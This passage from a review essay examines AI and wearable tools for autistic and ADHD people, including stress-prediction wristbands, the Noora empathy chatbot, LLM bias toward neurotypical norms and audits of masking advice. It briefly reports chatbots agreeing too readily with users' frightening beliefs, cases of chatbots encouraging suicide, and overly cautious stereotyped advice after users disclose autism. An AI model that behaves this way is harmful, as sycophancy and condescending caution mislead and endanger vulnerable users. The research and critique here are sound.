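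Distress is harder to predict. Stress can raise the heart rate and make the skin sweat, sometimes before anyone sees a change in behaviour, but so can running for a bus or opening a present. *Wearable Solutions Using Physiological Signals for Stress Monitoring* (Cano, Cubillos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 31 articles, not all of which included autistic people. It recommends setting a separate threshold for detecting stress in each person, because people's bodies react so differently.

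Their recommendation fits the results of a 2019 study they mention, in which Goodwin and colleagues had 20 autistic young people wear a wristband and tried to predict aggression towards others one minute ahead. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the software gives a higher risk score to a random moment before an incident than to a random calm moment. Guessing would score 0.5. A single model for everyone scored 0.71, while models fitted to each person averaged 0.84.

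In a later, larger study of 70 autistic young people in psychiatric hospitals, *Wearable Biosensing to Predict Imminent Aggressive Behavior in Psychiatric Inpatient Youths With Autism* (2023), Imbiriba and colleagues predicted aggressive behavior three minutes ahead with an AUC of 0.80. That could be enough time to turn off a noisy television or walk someone to a quieter room.

Even a fairly accurate monitor can produce many false alarms if outbursts are rare. Suppose a device checks a boy once a minute, and 20 of every 1,000 checks come shortly before an outburst. If it catches 80% of these and correctly ignores 80% of the calm moments, it gives 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones, so only about 8% of its warnings are correct. A carer who acted on every warning would keep interrupting the boy when he was calm, and might upset him.

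In *Before the Storm*, a psychiatrist describes a 2026 review of wrist and ankle wearables by Sheth and colleagues. The psychiatrist is hopeful about early warnings but acknowledges that many of the studies were small and few lasted long in everyday settings. The psychiatrist also writes that the goal is support, not surveillance, but the system described sends its alerts to caregivers and clinicians.

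### Who gets the warning

Cano and colleagues report that many autistic people find it hard to recognise their own emotions, and so may not notice that they are stressed. A private warning could help. Cano and colleagues describe Snap, a prototype wristband that combines automatic alerts with materials the wearer can fidget with, such as bubble wrap. For example, an autistic woman in a crowded office could feel the alert and go outside before the noise became unbearable, without her manager knowing. Snap's developers have done a preliminary test with autistic adults.

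If the same alert went to her manager, he might move her to a quieter desk, or decide that she was too fragile for client meetings. A child usually has even less control over what happens after an alert. A teacher who gets a message whenever a pupil flaps his hands can tell him to stop every time, even when flapping keeps him calm. Lovaas's therapists had to watch for such movements themselves, but a detector could watch all day, and the pupil might learn to mask.

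Self-injury is different because a child who bangs her head against a wall could seriously hurt herself. She may also be unable to ask for help or agree to wear a device. Adults who intervene are preventing an injury, whatever they think about typical behaviour. Self-injury is also common in the hospitals where researchers have tested the wristbands. It made up about 60% of the 6,665 incidents recorded in the study by Imbiriba and colleagues.

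There is a strong case for intervening when someone injures themselves, but it does not extend to harmless movements. Developers who label both head-banging and hand-flapping as "repetitive behaviour" leave the carer unable to tell which one needs an urgent response. Stopping a movement also does not treat its cause, so a child who bangs her head because she has an earache still needs a doctor.

Outbursts can have serious consequences for a child even when they hurt nobody. *Ecological Momentary Assessment of emotional dysregulation and outbursts among youth with ADHD* (Singh, Panchal and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of children under six with ADHD are excluded from mainstream preschool classes because of outbursts. It examines whether an algorithm for predicting outbursts would be practical in special education classrooms. Such predictions might keep a child in school if they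 helped a teacher calm things down, but they would be less welcome if the school used them to decide whom to exclude.

*Neurodiversity-Aware Multimodal Affective Computing for Neurodevelopmental Assessment* (2026) sets out a framework, not yet a working product, for software that infers emotion from behaviour. It requires developers to record how a person changes over time separately from how far they differ from the population average, and to take the situation into account. For example, if a boy flaps his hands 50 times on an ordinary day, 50 flaps would not be notable, but a sudden increase while he covers his ears might be worth asking about.

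### How questionnaires describe emotion

Developers of tools for managing emotion often need a questionnaire to label their data or measure the tool's effect. Many would look for a scale of "emotional dysregulation", which means difficulty managing intense or rapidly changing emotions. This difficulty is common in adults with ADHD, although the DSM-5 criteria for ADHD do not include it.

*Do you overreact to pressure, blow things out of proportion?* (Giri, Hellín López and colleagues, 2025) examines these scales from the standpoint of people with ADHD. One member of the team has an ADHD diagnosis. The team screened 7,809 studies and found 27 different questionnaires in the 90 that had used self-report questionnaires with adults with ADHD.

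| Problem | Questionnaires | Examples of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the person with a norm | 20 | "excessively", "more than others" |
| Judges the person's character | 13 | "touchy", "foolish" |
| Uses words normally applied to children | 3 | "tantrums", "clingy" |
| Fits no stage of a standard model of emotion regulation | 8 | |

The model in the last row divides regulation into identifying a need to regulate, choosing a strategy, carrying it out and monitoring whether it works. None of the 27 questionnaires covers the monitoring stage, so a man who walks round the block after an argument could not use any of them to record whether the walk helped. That is probably what he and the designer of an app would most want to know.

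The comparative wording is a problem for measurement as well as for dignity. To say whether he gets angry "more than others", the man has to guess how angry other people get, and he may base that guess on years of relatives telling him he overreacts. If an app then lowers his score, he may have become calmer or learned to hide his anger.

Some of the wording is less objectionable than the rest. Giri and colleagues count "overwhelmed" as a normative word, but many people with ADHD would choose it themselves. Their counts also do not measure how much the wording distorts the answers. They recommend interviewing adults with ADHD about how they understand each question, which would help to find out.

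Others with ADHD want clinicians to take emotional difficulties more seriously. *Emotions Feel Like Too Much?*, published by CHADD, a US organisation for people with ADHD, quotes a writer with ADHD who argues that patients and professionals should know about the link between ADHD and emotional dysregulation. He could agree with Giri and colleagues about the word "foolish" and still want treatment.

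### Wanting help with attention

Many people with ADHD also want help with attention for reasons unrelated to looking neurotypical. A student may want to finish a novel she is enjoying, and a self-employed plumber may want to remember to send invoices. Only two of the children whom Ling and Diamond interviewed were bothered by trouble controlling their attention, but those two are as entitled to help as the others are to be left alone.

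Adults have shown some interest in attention games that they can choose for themselves. pharmaphorum's *Akili exits the prescription DTx market, slashing staff* reports that people downloaded EndeavorOTC almost 126,000 times in the months after its release in June 2023, but it had only 4,170 active subscribers, about 3% of the downloads. The figures suggest that many adults wanted help and few found this product worth paying for, though they do not show why.

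Research on adults covers a wider range of aids. *Preliminary Results of a Scoping Review on Assistive Technologies for Adults* (2026) cites neurofeedback games that train attention and a randomised trial of a course that taught adults to structure their everyday lives with a smartphone. *r/ADHD* (2026) draws on what members of an online forum say about managing their time. Some people now also use chatbots for planning.

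A tool can serve the user's own aims even if its designers describe the user in terms of deficits. *Understood* (2025) presents a mixed-reality system that prompts adults with ADHD during conversations. Its designers attribute their difficulties to deficits in functions such as working memory. A user who keeps losing her thread in meetings may not care about this explanation if the prompts help her make her point.

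*Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity* (2025) proposes AI support for professionals with ADHD that keeps a human in the loop. Control over such a tool probably matters to the person using it. If a web designer sets her own laptop to interrupt her after ten minutes of reading the news, she can change the limit, ignore the reminder or delete the program. If her employer installs the same program and receives a record of every interruption, she may have to look busy all day, even if she thinks best while walking.

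## Language models as communication coaches and advisers

A man who wants to tell a colleague that her report is late can ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT to word the message. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of writing to produce text. Its draft reflects some idea of how a message to a colleague should sound, even though nobody gives the chatbot a target such as two seconds of eye contact.

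### How a norm gets into a chatbot

Language models pick up neurotypical norms partly from their training text, which also contains stereotypes of autistic people. Ruttenberg reports that the models show bias even against autistic traits one might expect them to treat favourably, such as honesty and directness. A chatbot built on such a model may treat a direct email as a mistake to correct.

Developers then adjust the model to people's preferences. Raters typically see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If the scores are a and b, the usual formula for the probability P that a rater prefers the first answer is:

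P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose 80% of raters prefer an email that opens with "I hope you're well", and 20% prefer one that begins with the request. Under the formula, the friendly email scores about 1.4 points higher. Developers train the chatbot to earn high scores, so it will tend to write the friendly opening for everyone, including people who prefer the direct one, even if no one has decided that direct emails are wrong.

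A company that builds a product on the model can add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. An employer might use it to ask for "warm and professional" messages, and the model's training would determine how it interprets those words.

A chatbot that coaches people also needs criteria for scoring what they say. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) describes an AI coach for the general public. The researchers analysed its feedback under six headings, including validating emotions, avoiding unsolicited advice and avoiding "self-orientation" (turning the conversation to oneself). People who received the coaching moved closer to standard models of empathic communication. By such criteria, a woman who answers a friend's bad news with a similar story of her own has made an error, although she may be trying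 to show him that he isn't alone. Because the criteria are the same for everyone, people whose habits are further from them have to change more.

### Noora, a coach for empathetic replies

Researchers at Stanford University built Noora, a chatbot with which autistic people practise replying to good and bad news. Koegel, Ponder and colleagues describe the exercise in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Empathetic Statements in Autistic Adolescents and Adults*. Noora presents a statement such as "My current job is too stressful" and reads it aloud. The user marks it as positive, neutral or negative, then types or speaks a reply. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, grades the reply as correct or incorrect and explains why. Noora shows confetti if the reply is correct; otherwise it gives advice and a better reply that the researchers wrote in advance.

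The researchers prepared about 330 statements, some with the help of a language model, and checked them all. They gave GPT-4 grading instructions and a few examples. To make the examples, they had a language model simulate users with different personalities, picked out the difficult cases and wrote the feedback they wanted. GPT-4 then applied the team's standard to almost 4,000 replies that nobody had seen before.

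Noora often graded replies more strictly than people did. Two raters, one trained in computer science and the other in special education, checked 300 of the grades and agreed with 85% of them. When Noora mentioned feeling stressed, one participant answered, "Sorry to hear that. Me too." The raters accepted this reply, but Noora marked it wrong because "Me too" moved the focus to the participant. Noora also rejected a friendly reply for containing too many questions, and sometimes marked kind replies wrong because of their grammar. The raters did not share these rules, which probably came from GPT-4's training or from overgeneralizing the team's examples.

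Noora had marked about half of the replies in the sample wrong. In all the disagreements that Koegel and colleagues describe, Noora had wrongly rejected a reply. If that was true of all 45 disagreements, about a third of the corrections in the sample were unjustified, and a user who already distrusts her own instincts would have no way of telling which.

Twenty autistic adolescents and adults tried an early version of Noora. Their comments led to changes such as the confetti and statements with a clearer emotion, but the researchers still wrote the model answers.

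### What the Noora trial found

The trial had 30 autistic participants aged 11 to 35, 26 of them male. All could hold a 20-minute conversation but gave a suitable reply to no more than 60% of the emotional statements in a first test. The researchers randomly assigned 15 to use Noora and 15 to a waiting list, but had to replace the first ten people in the Noora group because a fault had shown them statements that did not call for empathy. They asked the Noora group for ten replies a day, five days a week, for about four weeks.

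To see whether the practice carried over to conversations with people, a specialist video-chatted with each participant and mentioned at least three pieces of bad news and two of good news. "Bummer" counted as a suitable response to a bad day, but "Everyone has bad days. It's no big deal" did not.

| Group | Suitable replies before | Suitable replies after |
|---|---|---|
| Noora | 16.7% | 50.9% |
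| Waiting list | 28.9% | 31.4% |

The difference in improvement was statistically significant (p < 0.01). If a conversation contained only five such statements, the Noora group's improvement amounts to nearly two more suitable replies per conversation. (Koegel and colleagues also give the average gain as 37.7 percentage points, which does not match the 34.2 in the table.)

The Noora study is good evidence that practising with a chatbot can change what people say to another person, at least soon after the practice ends. It is weaker evidence that the practice had to be with a chatbot, because the waiting list group did no practice. The video test also used the same kind of statement and the same idea of a good reply as the exercise. In Noora, a single judgement about what counts as empathy determines the label, target, feedback and outcome measure, whereas a norm could enter through each of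 these separately in the app for the girl with ADHD described earlier.

Stanford HAI's *An AI Social Coach Is Teaching Empathy to People with Autism* (2025), the university's own account, describes participants as learning empathy, but the results fit a change in what they said better than a change in what they understood or felt. Participants correctly identified the emotion of a statement 93% of the time, although recognising that a stressful job is bad news, for example, is easy. One participant gave suitable replies to 88% of the first 50 statements in the app but to only 20% in the first video conversation, so this person could already produce such replies when an exercise asked for them.

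In *Noora*, a post on the blog Autism Answers Back, an autistic writer objects that the chatbot trains only one side of the conversation. The writer accepts that participants reached the target but notes that nobody measured whether they felt less lonely or whether the other person understood them better. The writer proposes model answers by autistic people and training for both sides. Another system, NeuroBridge, already coaches neurotypical people.

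Participants' answers give Noora some support. Eleven of the 15 said they could use the skills regularly and that the skills fitted their conversations, and 14 would recommend the program. The number who felt confident or very confident about responding to other people's good or bad fortune rose from seven to nine, but fell from six to four among people on the waiting list. Koegel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effects on relationships or employment.

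They also reply to critics from the neurodiversity movement, arguing that many autistic people want to improve their social communication, and 51 of the 53 people they spoke to said they did. They left out two adolescents who did not agree to take part. This is a strong answer to the charge that researchers imposed the training on people. It does not settle which rubric to use, because someone can want easier conversations without wanting to stop saying "Me too".

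*Stanford scientists' AI chatbot helps autistic adults improve face-to-face communication, studies show* (Dolan, 2026) also describes a second study, in which three autistic interns at a hospital used Noora before or after their shifts. Job coaches tested them during the working day by making remarks about mistakes or feeling overwhelmed. All three improved, and one went from replying suitably about half the time to between 75% and 100% of the time. The interns started at different times, which makes it less likely that something else at the hospital caused the change, but three people are too few to predict how others would do.

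The team has since added exercises on giving compliments and on talking "the right amount", which someone has to define. FindATrial's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Using AI to Improve Social Communication in Individuals with Autism*, lists an estimated enrolment of 540, so much better evidence may follow. Other developers are building similar coaches. Albert Tang's *SocialWise* (2026) presents a prototype in which autistic users rehearse situations such as ordering food and receive feedback on their tone, their engagement and other ways to phrase a reply.

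### Autistic workers and advice they liked

Noora gives its users exercises, but most people who use a chatbot bring their own problem. In *It's the only thing I can trust*, Jang, Moharana and colleagues (2024) had 11 autistic workers ask two chatbots about social difficulties at work. One was GPT-4 with added instructions, and the other was a person pretending to be a chatbot. Both looked like software, so a general liking for machines could not explain a preference for one over the other.

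Nine of the 11 workers preferred GPT-4, and nine wanted to keep using it for such advice. Many had little support at work and had relied on friends and relatives, sometimes with painful results. They liked being able to ask anything without fear of reprisal and having unspoken neurotypical rules spelled out. *As an Autistic Person Myself* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes the study, adds that workers valued step-by-step instructions and a polite, enthusiastic tone. A person typing under time pressure can hardly match GPT-4's neat lists, so workers may have preferred it partly for its presentation. The study also doesn't show that they would choose a chatbot over an experienced job coach.

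Jang and colleagues then showed the answers to a counsellor who prepares neurodivergent people for employment. She liked that a chatbot is available whenever someone needs it. But she found that GPT-4 made assumptions with no basis in the question and tended to treat the user as neurotypical, and she worried that workers would follow harmful advice. For example, one participant asked how to make connections at a conference. A chatbot might suggest joining a group at the evening reception, which is ordinary advice but doesn't help someone who cannot follow speech in a noisy room.

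The coach's objection was therefore partly that the advice did not take autism into account, not that the workers should have tried harder to fit in. Jang and colleagues connect the disagreement to an old dispute about whether designers should give disabled people what they ask for or what a professional thinks is good for them. The workers know their jobs and what they can tolerate, while the coach has seen what happens to other people who try similar things. Neither had seen how this advice worked out, because the workers judged it during the session. A follow-up a month later could have shown whether it helped.

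GPT-4 is now an old model, so the coach's specific complaints may no longer apply. Researchers can still test her general concern by checking whether newer models give different advice when told the user is autistic.

### What models assume about autistic people

Telling a model that someone is autistic helps only if the model can describe autism reasonably accurately. Park and colleagues investigated this with GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They asked it to invent three characters with jobs, personalities and daily routines, then to choose one to be autistic, explain the choice and change the description if necessary. They repeated this 800 times with different mixes of gender and age.

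Gender and profession affected which character the model chose. Its explanations were often positive about autistic representation and diversity, but the descriptions were mostly negative and focused on deficits. Park and colleagues call this the bias paradox. For example, a model might write that including an autistic character makes a story richer, then rewrite her as someone who struggles to talk to anyone. The friendly language makes the stereotype harder to notice, and a simple check for insulting words would miss it.

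GPT-3.5 is even older than GPT-4, and inventing characters is different from giving advice. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) examines the question using GPT-4o-mini, a later but small model. *Investigating Normative Bias in AI-mediated Cross-neurotype Communication* (Haroon, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) examines conversations between autistic and non-autistic people. In that study, the model's responses presented neurotypical styles as preferable and blamed the autistic person for conflicts. Mentioning autism and neurodiversity in the prompt reduced this bias in some situations.

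Disclosing autism can also have a drawback. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) examines how a chatbot's advice changes when users say they are autistic. PsyPost's *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious stereotypical advice* reports that some participants found the cautious advice patronising or infantilising, and one compared it to advice for Spock, the unemotional character in *Star Trek*. Others felt that a warning about overstimulation showed an understanding of how exhausting social events can be.

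The researchers call this a safety-opportunity paradox. If an autistic woman asks a chatbot whether to go to a party, advice to stay at home could protect her from a miserable evening or deprive her of a friendship. The chatbot can't tell from her diagnosis which is more likely, but it would have to guess less if it asked about the noise, the guests and what she hoped for.

### What happens when the model knows

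Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, tested two more recent models, OpenAI's gpt-5-chat-latest and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6. They used 24 requests, which included planning tasks, explaining technical ideas, responding to distress and helping someone act more "normal". The models answered each request under three conditions:

- with no system prompt
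- with a profile of a user who was autistic, dyslexic, had ADHD, or was both autistic and had ADHD
- with the same profile and four instructions, one of which told the model not to advise masking

With four profiles, this produced 576 answers. Two language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 for masking reinforcement, meaning how strongly it encouraged the user to suppress neurodivergent traits or act neurotypical. The table gives the average scores.

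| Model | No system prompt | Profile only | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| gpt-5-chat-latest | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The profile alone made almost no difference. Adding the instructions reduced the score by 44% for the Anthropic model and 36% for the OpenAI one. Elsewhere, the paper gives the scores with the instructions as 0.29 and 0.40, which would make the reductions somewhat larger. The averages are low partly because many of the requests had nothing to do with acting normal. The score fell most when the user asked for help acting normal.

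This result was partly built into the test, since the instructions forbade what the judges were scoring, and it shows that the models partly followed those instructions. The more useful finding is that developers can't expect a model to stop recommending masking just because it has been told the user is neurodivergent.

In one request, a user whose boss kept telling them to "read the room" asked how to force themselves to act more normal. Without a system prompt, both models gave tips on behaving like a neurotypical person in meetings. With the full instructions, both rejected that goal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. One added, "That's a them problem, not a you problem." This could relieve someone who thinks they are entirely at fault. But someone who has decided to mask until their probation ends would get the developer's view of masking instead of the help they asked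 for. The instructions replace a neurotypical norm with a norm against conforming, neither of which the user chose. How much weight the user's request should carry also depends on whether masking harms people's health.

With the full instructions, the models also wrote answers that were 22% longer, had about two more headings, and used words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" much less often. Gupta and Buryi did not ask neurodivergent people to rate the answers, so it is unclear whether the changes helped.

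The judges also scored infantilisation and stereotyping, but agreed too little for the scores to be reliable, so the audit cannot test the complaint in the Spock study about patronising advice. Gupta and Buryi take the low scores as some evidence that chatbots are not broadly patronising, but the judges' disagreement makes that evidence weak. Both companies have also released newer models since the test.

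### Everyday use

Neurodivergent people can write their own instructions for language models without waiting for developers to write better ones. Gupta and Buryi cite research by Carik and colleagues on 61 Reddit communities, which found 20 ways neurodivergent people use language models. Many users thought the standard answers were too neurotypical, so they wrote prompts describing how they think and what format they wanted. For example, a man with ADHD could tell a chatbot to give him one step at a time, and change the instruction if it annoyed him.

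*I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of everyday use. It analyses 3,984 posts about ChatGPT from Reddit, X and Tumblr, written between January 2023 and September 2025 by people who described themselves as autistic. The largest group of benefits involved translating between autistic and neurotypical ways of communicating. People pasted in confusing messages to look for hidden meanings, or asked ChatGPT to soften their own. One user wanted to tell a colleague that they had written three times in a week and received only vague replies. ChatGPT turned this into a calm request for the colleague to take the lead on the problem.

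Others used ChatGPT when they could not get started on a task or were too upset to think. One person told ChatGPT they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and said the answer helped. Some preferred ChatGPT because they did not have to mask with it or worry about exhausting their friends, though it could also help the same person mask at work.

One user came to run every email through ChatGPT and felt that algorithms were "interacting with people through me", which they called "the ultimate masking". Each success seemed to confirm that their own words were not good enough. Other users warned that ChatGPT agrees too readily, which is dangerous when someone asks it to confirm a diagnosis or a frightening belief. Some rejected it because of its effects on the environment or on artists' work.

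Ma and colleagues identified 239 codes (short descriptions of points in the posts) for benefits and 50 for risks. The higher count for benefits does not mean that they outweigh the risks, because one serious delusion could matter more than help with a hundred emails. The researchers could not verify that the writers were autistic or that they had written the posts without AI. Autistic people who do not speak or who need a great deal of support are probably missing from the sample.

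Neurodivergent students have raised a related problem with productivity tools. According to Gupta and Buryi, *Rethinking productivity with GenAI* (2025) by Jamshed, Heung and colleagues criticises the neuronormativity of generative AI tools of this kind. For example, a planner might divide an essay into 14 equal daily tasks for a student with ADHD who writes best in one long burst. That schedule is based on the assumption that steady work is the right kind, and it would show her as behind for 13 days if she wrote the whole essay on the last day.

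Autistic people also use chatbots for emotional support. *Reimagining Support* (2025) surveyed 200 autistic adults about using AI to cope with negative self-talk. Ma and colleagues cite it for the finding that chatbots tend to give abstract advice, while autistic people often need something specific. For example, "be kinder to yourself" is not much use to someone who cannot tell what to do differently.

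### Private help and a single way of writing

A post on UTS Education Express, a University of Technology Sydney blog, argues that chatbots give neurodivergent people control, because people choose these tools and adapt them to their own purposes, whereas clinics and schools often impose support on them. A student can rehearse a difficult conversation at midnight without needing a diagnosis, joining a waiting list or being judged. The post adds that free chatbots could narrow the gap with wealthier students, who already have better access to personal help from people.

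The same post warns that these tools may strengthen the pressure to mask and reduce the acceptance of difference. If every direct writer has ChatGPT soften their emails, their colleagues never learn that a short email can be friendly. Someone who keeps writing "Send me the file by noon" then seems ruder, because fewer people write that way. Each person may benefit from using the tool, but their use makes the standard harder for everyone else to escape.

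This prediction is plausible, but none of the studies described here measured whether workplaces have become less tolerant of direct writing. Acting on it would also be hardest for the people with the least power. An autistic employee who could lose his job over a blunt email has a good reason to soften it, even if the office would be better off with more blunt emails. Ma and colleagues suggest sharing the work between writer and reader by adding a note to the original message, which might explain that the writer's directness is a sign of honesty, not aggression. This would leave his words unchanged but would also reveal something about him that he may prefer to keep private.

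### The objection to chatbots in therapy

Autistics for Autistics (A4A), a Canadian organisation run by autistic people, rejects the use of chatbots in autism therapy. Its board's statement, A4A Ontario's *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (22 November 2026), mainly argues that people need people. It argues that many autistic people already find it hard to make friends, and that a chatbot can make it easier to stop trying. Neurotypical norms are a lesser concern, though the statement does mention a machine that "teaches" a child to smile. A better rubric would not answer the main objection, because even a chatbot that fully accepted a child's way of communicating would take the place of a person.

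A4A Ontario is most persuasive about young children. It describes therapy in which a child as young as three plays with an AI toy while the therapist watches on monitors from another room. A three-year-old can't choose this arrangement or easily refuse it, and time with the toy may replace time with an adult. Meng and colleagues' trial of the Qrobot penguin gives this concern some support, since parents rated children without the robot higher for social motivation. But A4A Ontario offers no evidence for its claim that such programs exist solely to save therapy centre owners money.

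The argument is weaker where no person is available, or where the chatbot helps someone deal with people, as it does for the man who asks for help with an email to his colleague. Some of the users Ma and colleagues studied turned to ChatGPT to avoid wearing out the people they loved, which could protect those relationships or gradually make them less close.

A4A Ontario also cites cases of chatbots encouraging people to kill themselves. Noora's designers tried to reduce such risks by writing its statements in advance and preventing open-ended conversation. Koegel agrees with A4A that a chatbot should not be a friend or companion, and in Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks* she recommends having an expert in the room. In the Noora trial, though, participants practised without an expert, and the researchers did not contact them for about four weeks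 after their first session.

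## Whether moving people toward neurotypical behaviour helps or harms them

Critics of robots and chatbots that coach people to act neurotypical believe that acting this way exhausts people and damages their mental health. Supporters believe that it brings friends, jobs and independence. Most of the evidence on both sides comes not from research on AI but from studies of autistic people's daily lives, laboratory experiments, and trials of therapy delivered by people. Hardly any of it concerns ADHD. In trials of robots, smartglasses and chatbots, some users changed the behaviour the system trained, but the main outcome measures did not include masking, and most of the trials lasted only weeks or months.

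### Eye contact

Some of the most detailed evidence on eye contact comes from what autistic people have posted online. In *How do adults and teens with self-declared Autism Spectrum Disorder experience eye contact?*, Trevisan, Roberts and colleagues (2017) analysed posts by 354 members of Wrong Planet, a forum for autistic people, and ten YouTube videos. They sorted the relevant passages by theme, and 479 passages described what eye contact was like.

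| What people described | Passages |
|---|---|
| Feeling exposed, or too intimate with the other person | 125 |
| Awkwardness, or not knowing when and how long to look | 116 |
| Overload, mostly from trying to look and listen at once | 94 |
| Fear, pain, or physical reactions such as nausea | 82 |
| Trouble reading other people's eyes or sending the right signals | 62 |

The passages about overload matter most for training. In 81 of the 94, people wrote that they could not take in speech properly while looking at someone's eyes. One person found it ironic that others thought them attentive only when they had stopped being able to concentrate. If a child has this difficulty, a robot that rewards eye contact could be rewarding the child for listening less.

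In 21 passages, others acknowledged that eye contact was useful for things like job interviews, dealing with customers and dating. One worked in sales and had to make eye contact constantly despite hating it. Another had mastered it and found that life was easier when people thought them honest and interested. The most common technique people shared was to look at the nose, the mouth or the whole face, which most people can't distinguish from eye contact, though a precise gaze tracker might. Some had practised in small steps, starting with photographs or a mirror. One tapped their toes to count to five, then glanced away to avoid staring.

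These people had chosen the goal and could stop whenever they liked. In 29 passages, people described how adults had pressed them as children to make eye contact, or objected to such pressure. Almost all were critical, and some called the experience traumatic.

Trevisan and colleagues could not check anyone's diagnosis, and people who find eye contact distressing are probably more likely to post about it. The counts therefore show the range of experiences, but not how common each one is among autistic people.

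In *Look me in the eyes*, Hadjikhani, Åsberg Johnels and colleagues (2017) looked for signs of this discomfort in the brain. They scanned 23 autistic and 20 non-autistic people, aged 10 to 42, who watched short videos of faces that stayed neutral or became happy, angry or afraid. Everyone saw the same videos under two conditions, one in which they could look wherever they liked and one in which they had to look at a red cross between the eyes.

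When people looked freely, the two groups had similar activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain that responds to emotion and threat. With the cross, the autistic group had more activity there. The difference was largest for frightened faces, but it also appeared for happy ones.

Hadjikhani and colleagues concluded that forcing autistic people to make eye contact in therapy might increase their anxiety. They also worried that people who avoid looking at eyes miss important information, and suggested helping them get used to eye contact gradually. But they did not ask participants how they felt or track their eyes in the scanner. They also tested the fixation cross only on faces, so part of the effect may come from having to keep one's gaze still.

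*Eye Gaze in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (2022), by Stuart, Whitehouse and colleagues, found that eight of 11 imaging studies supported the idea that autistic people avoid looking at people's eyes to reduce unpleasant arousal. The evidence on very young children is less clear. Trevisan and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which autistic two-year-olds, once prompted to look at someone's eyes, looked away no sooner than other toddlers. Some children may find eyes uninteresting, and training them to look would probably distress them less than it would a child who finds eyes frightening.

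### Masking and mental health

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Mental Health Outcomes Associated with Camouflaging* (Khudiakova, Russell and colleagues, 2024) pooled correlations from 14 studies of 3,478 autistic people. Nearly all the studies measured masking with a questionnaire that asks how often people copy others, hide their traits or put on an act.

| Measure | Correlation with masking (r) |
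|---|---|
| Depression | 0.36 |
| General anxiety | 0.27 |
| Social anxiety | 0.24 |
| Mental wellbeing | −0.13 |

The correlation between masking and depression is 0.36 on a scale from −1 to 1, so people who mask more tend to be more depressed. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, which is about 13%. Most of the variation in depression is therefore unrelated to masking scores.

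Khudiakova and colleagues found too few studies of suicidality to pool. A later review of 11 studies, *Camouflaging and suicide behavior in adults with autism spectrum condition* (Pérez-Arqueros, Jamett-Cuevas and colleagues, 2025), found that people who masked more were consistently at higher risk of suicidal behaviour. How masking might contribute to that risk remains unclear.

The most recent review, *The relationship between autistic camouflaging and mental health* (2026) by Kiger Hodge and Kuhl Meltzoff, covers 48 studies. The link between camouflaging and poorer mental health was generally strongest for "assimilation", which includes forcing oneself through social situations and feeling unable to be oneself. It was weaker for "compensation", such as preparing what to say. If this difference reflects cause and effect, a tool that helps with compensation is less risky than one that trains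 people to assimilate. They advise caution about interventions that encourage masking, especially assimilation. They also found a similar link in non-autistic people.

These correlations do not show that masking causes the problems. The effect could run the other way, since a woman who is already anxious may keep her hands still for fear of ridicule. Bullying could also cause both the anxiety and the masking. The questionnaires overlap too, because some of the assimilation questions are about avoiding people, a common sign of social anxiety. A person with social anxiety would therefore score high on both scales even if they rarely hid anything.

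The link between masking and poor mental health shrinks when researchers adjust for other factors. *Is social camouflaging associated with anxiety and depression in autistic adults?* found that masking only slightly improved predictions of anxiety and depression based on autistic traits and age. Petrova (2026), in *Social anxiety, not masking, may drive mental health struggles in autistic adults*, reports on a study of 113 autistic adults by Roisenberg and colleagues. Masking no longer predicted depression, distress or quality of life once they adjusted for social anxiety and social difficulties. But all the participants had social anxiety and were interested in treatment for it. Adjusting for anxiety would also hide a real harm if masking makes people socially anxious and that anxiety then makes them depressed.

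Following people over time is a better test of whether masking or mental health difficulties come first. Van der Putten, Mol and colleagues (2025), in *Camouflaging in autism*, gave questionnaires to 332 autistic adults in the Netherlands twice, about two years apart. As in other studies, those who masked more at the start also had more mental health difficulties then. But over the two years, difficulties decreased slightly among people who masked more and increased among those who masked less. The effect was tiny, explaining less than 1% more of the variation when added to the statistical model.

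This is evidence against the idea that more masking soon leads to worse mental health, but it does not show that masking is safe. On average, the participants were 52 and had been diagnosed at 44, so many had probably masked for decades, and any harm may have come long before the first questionnaire. The second questionnaire also fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people may have had fewer occasions to mask.

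Masking also has benefits. A systematic review, *The Consequences of Social Camouflaging in Autistic Adults* (2025), lists avoiding stigma and connecting with others among the short-term benefits, and damage to identity, late diagnosis and poorer mental health among the long-term harms. Khudiakova and colleagues include a dissertation in which people who masked more had more mental health problems but also more success in work and education. One autistic adviser to van der Putten and colleagues described weighing the downsides every day and concluding that "this balancing act gives me enough".

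An adult can reconsider that decision, but a six-year-old whom a robot praises for keeping still never made it. None of these studies tested what happens when someone teaches a child to mask. Researchers testing training systems could look for signs of masking, but they would need a measure suited to children. According to Kiger Hodge and Kuhl Meltzoff, the usual questionnaire has been validated only for people aged 16 and over, and most of the systems are for younger children.

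### Testing the double empathy problem

In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues published an experiment that seemed to confirm Milton's thesis that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other. As in the game of telephone, participants passed a story along a chain, each retelling it to the next. According to *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions*, which reanalysed the sessions, 72 adults took part, which works out at nine chains of eight people. Three chains were entirely autistic, three were entirely non-autistic and three were half and half.

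The all-autistic chains kept as many details of the story as the non-autistic ones. The mixed chains lost details faster, and people in them felt less rapport with their partners. These results count against the idea that autistic people simply communicate badly, because the all-autistic chains should then have done worst.

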